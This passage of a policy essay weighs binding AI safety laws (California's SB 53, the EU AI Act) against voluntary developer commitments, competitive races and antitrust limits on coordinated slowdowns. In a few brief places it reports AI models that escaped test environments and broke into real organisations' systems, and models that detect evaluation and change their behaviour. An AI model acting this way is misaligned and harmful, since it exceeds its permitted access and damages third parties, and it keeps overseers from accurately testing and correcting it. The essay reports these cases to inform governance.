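
The experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards. "Competitive dynamics", a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities at the top of the list. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that this kind of race would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, within five years.

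The experts also considered a scenario with "pragmatic" safeguards. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was not one of the five, though they put its chance above 5%. They apparently thought safeguards would reduce the danger from racing more than they would reduce some other dangers.

These figures are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The category also includes races between states, which no national law can control. The study therefore supports doing something about the race, but it is weaker evidence that binding rules would work better than an agreement that the parties kept.

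### When the developer can rewrite the rule

California's SB 53 makes a promise in a developer's safety framework legally binding only while the promise remains in the framework. If the developer in the earlier example had promised to hold back any model that provided substantial biological uplift, it could delete the promise once a rival released a similar model. SB 53 is therefore weakest under intense competition, when the public most needs it.

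The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer must publish a new version and a justification within 30 days only if it makes a "material modification".

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows why it matters which document contains a promise. The pledge was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) describes as "public but non-binding". Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. It says this framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents.

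If the pledge appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, California probably could not have enforced it even before the revision, so dropping it would not have removed a legal duty.

The result would have been only slightly different if Anthropic had used one document for both purposes. The pledge would have been enforceable for less than eight weeks, from 1 January 2026 until the revision took effect on 24 February. Anthropic would then have had until 26 March to publish its reasons. SB 53 sets no standard for those reasons, so "Our competitors are moving ahead" could have been sufficient.

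SB 53 also gives developers a reason to keep two documents. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to make its boldest promises in a voluntary policy and limit the framework the state can enforce to promises it is sure it can keep. Anthropic uses two documents but may not have had this motive, since a separate framework also makes it clearer which promises are legally binding. A developer that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

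In the EU, a developer can rewrite its framework, but it must still meet the legal duty that the framework is meant to fulfill. The table shows what would happen if the developer in the example raised the amount of biological uplift it tolerates.

| | California | EU, for a developer that signed the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much uplift is too much | The developer | The developer proposes a limit, and the AI Office can disagree |
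| What the developer must do after raising the limit | Publish and justify the change within 30 days, if it is material | Give the AI Office the new framework, and explain in its reports why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| What remains enforceable | The new, looser framework | The duty in the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Strongest response | A fine of up to $1 million for breaking the framework | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or a restriction or recall |

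The Commission could therefore argue that a developer has broken the law even if it followed its own framework. This protects the public better when developers generally weaken their promises, provided the Commission is willing to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. It has not yet fined anyone on that ground. In February 2026 it could not have fined Anthropic at all, because its enforcement powers took effect only in August.

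Falling standards can also weaken American negligence law, because courts consider what other companies in an industry do. If every developer stopped running uplift studies, a developer that skipped one could argue that it had followed normal practice. However, courts do not have to accept this defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the industry did not provide them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

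### What regulators lose when cooperation fades

Regulators need developers' help to find problems, even when they have strong legal powers.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. None of the three state laws clearly requires such a search. A less cooperative company could have left the records unread and truthfully said it knew of no incidents.

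OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. An outside official who received only a quarterly summary would have had little chance of noticing the problem sooner.

CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. The evaluators Anthropic invited can see more, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in most laboratories, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The European Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, so it would lose less access than CAISI or invited evaluators if developers stopped cooperating.

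Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future laws, because policymakers may choose badly if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Companies' help in producing that evidence is becoming more valuable as models become harder to test. According to Rost, recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A regulator would therefore want the developer's researchers to explain what they think the model is doing.

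Binding rules can also reduce cooperation. If a company could be fined for every escape it discovers, its lawyers might prefer that it not search old test records. Legislators can limit this problem by requiring the search and by punishing concealment much more severely than a promptly reported accident.

### How developers have behaved politically

Developers' political conduct since 2025 does not show a steady loss of goodwill. In March 2025, several companies stressed competition when advising the White House on AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome policy decisions would determine.

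Later that year, companies divided over SB 53. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Anthropic supported it, OpenAI and Meta praised parts of it without endorsing it, and the investor Andreessen Horowitz objected. Anthropic also wanted the law to go further by requiring developers to disclose more detail about their tests and safeguards and allowing regulators to update the rules.

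AI companies and their executives have funded both sides of the political fight over regulation. Leading the Future, the group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and favours one national framework over separate state laws. Soon afterwards, Meta set up its own political groups to support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future personally, so his donations don't prove the company's position. Officials still have reason to be careful about a company's public support for regulation when its leaders fund campaigns against the people who write it.

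Industry positions moved towards regulation in 2026. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for US-led international technical standards on 21 September.

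In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

- developers must assess the risks of their models;
- developers must test their models and submit to audits;
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies;
- the law must set speed limits that prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds each new generation of AI without human help;
- the law must pace progress at the frontier more generally.

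A company that had lost all goodwill would be unlikely to propose such a law unless it expected to benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Mills reports a similar criticism, that safety rules could protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. These concerns are a good reason to check each proposal closely, including whether it exempts small developers, but they do not show that the proposed safeguards are unnecessary.

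### Objections to the argument

**The race affects legislatures too.** If competition makes companies abandon promises, it may also make governments abandon laws. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Its supporters expect that less regulation will bring a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security. Abiri rejects all three claims:

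- **A lasting lead.** The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by cutting safety rules may soon vanish.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- **National security.** A country that deregulates makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to obtain, including for its enemies.

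Abiri's point about security is the most convincing, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it. The figures on the performance gap support either side. If leads are short, cutting corners gains little, but a country that slows down could also lose its lead within months. The evidence on innovation is indirect because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules.

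Recent history partly supports the objection. Congress has considered blocking state AI laws, and California weakened its rules before adopting them. But laws already in force are harder to undo than voluntary commitments. Anthropic dropped its pledge without anyone else's consent, while California's legislature would have to pass another bill to repeal SB 53. The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but left its safety duties for frontier models unchanged.

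American and European laws cannot stop a Chinese developer from training a dangerous model for its own market. Voluntary promises cannot either, and a law can at least cover foreign companies that sell in the United States or Europe. The limited reach of these laws is therefore a weak argument for relying on voluntary promises. It is a stronger argument against very costly rules, which could help unregulated rivals catch up.

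International agreement could reduce this problem. Amodei doubts that the most ambitious agreements are likely, but mentions a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a more ambitious precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Software would be harder to inspect than missiles, which are large and hard to copy.

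**Early rules may set the wrong standard.** A law that had named one biological test in 2024 might now require companies to run a test that almost every model passes. This is a good reason to let a regulator update technical details. The objection is weaker against general duties, such as the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks, because developers can meet those duties with better methods as they appear. Voluntary standards can become outdated too, and a company under pressure may replace an outdated test with an easier one.

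**Companies can make voluntary commitments faster than governments can pass laws.** Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei announced the commitment on outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, and that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. California took almost two years to go from the first version of SB 1047 to a law in force. Speed matters because leading developers release new models every few months.

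But companies can use promises to try out a rule before legislators adopt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees in sport and automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and later became law. These examples are encouraging, but they include only safeguards that survived, not promises that companies made and then abandoned.

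**A company that drops a promise may still want a law.** In the two-developer game, a developer drops its safeguard but would still gain from a law that made both developers keep theirs. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, and in November it proposed a binding law.

A company that breaks or weakens a promise may therefore still be willing to cooperate if its rivals must do the same, so a broken or weakened promise is not always a sign of bad faith.

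### Could developers agree to slow down without a law?

Binding rules would be less necessary if developers could make a firm agreement among themselves. In the United States, antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harms and benefits to competition.

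In the September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate safety talks between companies or at least enable them, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

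On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their damages.

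The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. That may not be enough, because companies do not violate Section 1 merely by reaching the same view and acting on it separately. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs, although companies can work together on security without agreeing to slow down.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The legal risk therefore depends on what the companies do together.

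| What developers might do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One developer slows down or invites in evaluators on its own | Low |
| Several developers ask for a law or an exemption | Low |
| Developers warn each other about threats | Fairly low, if they do not share business plans |
| Developers agree on a common safety standard | Uncertain, because it could exclude rivals or raise prices |
| Developers agree to limit how fast they improve their models | High |

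This helps explain why Amodei and Altman disagreed. OpenAI could match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators without an agreement, but a shared speed limit would be much harder to defend. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption in July 2026, but according to Mills it would cover only sharing information about threats.

A broader exemption has little support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Constantin says Europe has no body that companies could ask for a waiver.

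For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business group and published selected answers without a count, so this was not a representative survey.

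Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would make an agreement legally safer, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Another expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected this defence.

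One expert concluded that regulating in advance was the best policy, because major developers had shown that they do not act on incentives to keep AI safe. A law could also solve much of the antitrust problem. If Congress set a common speed limit on AI development, each developer would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal with its rivals, and any that ignored the limit would face a penalty.
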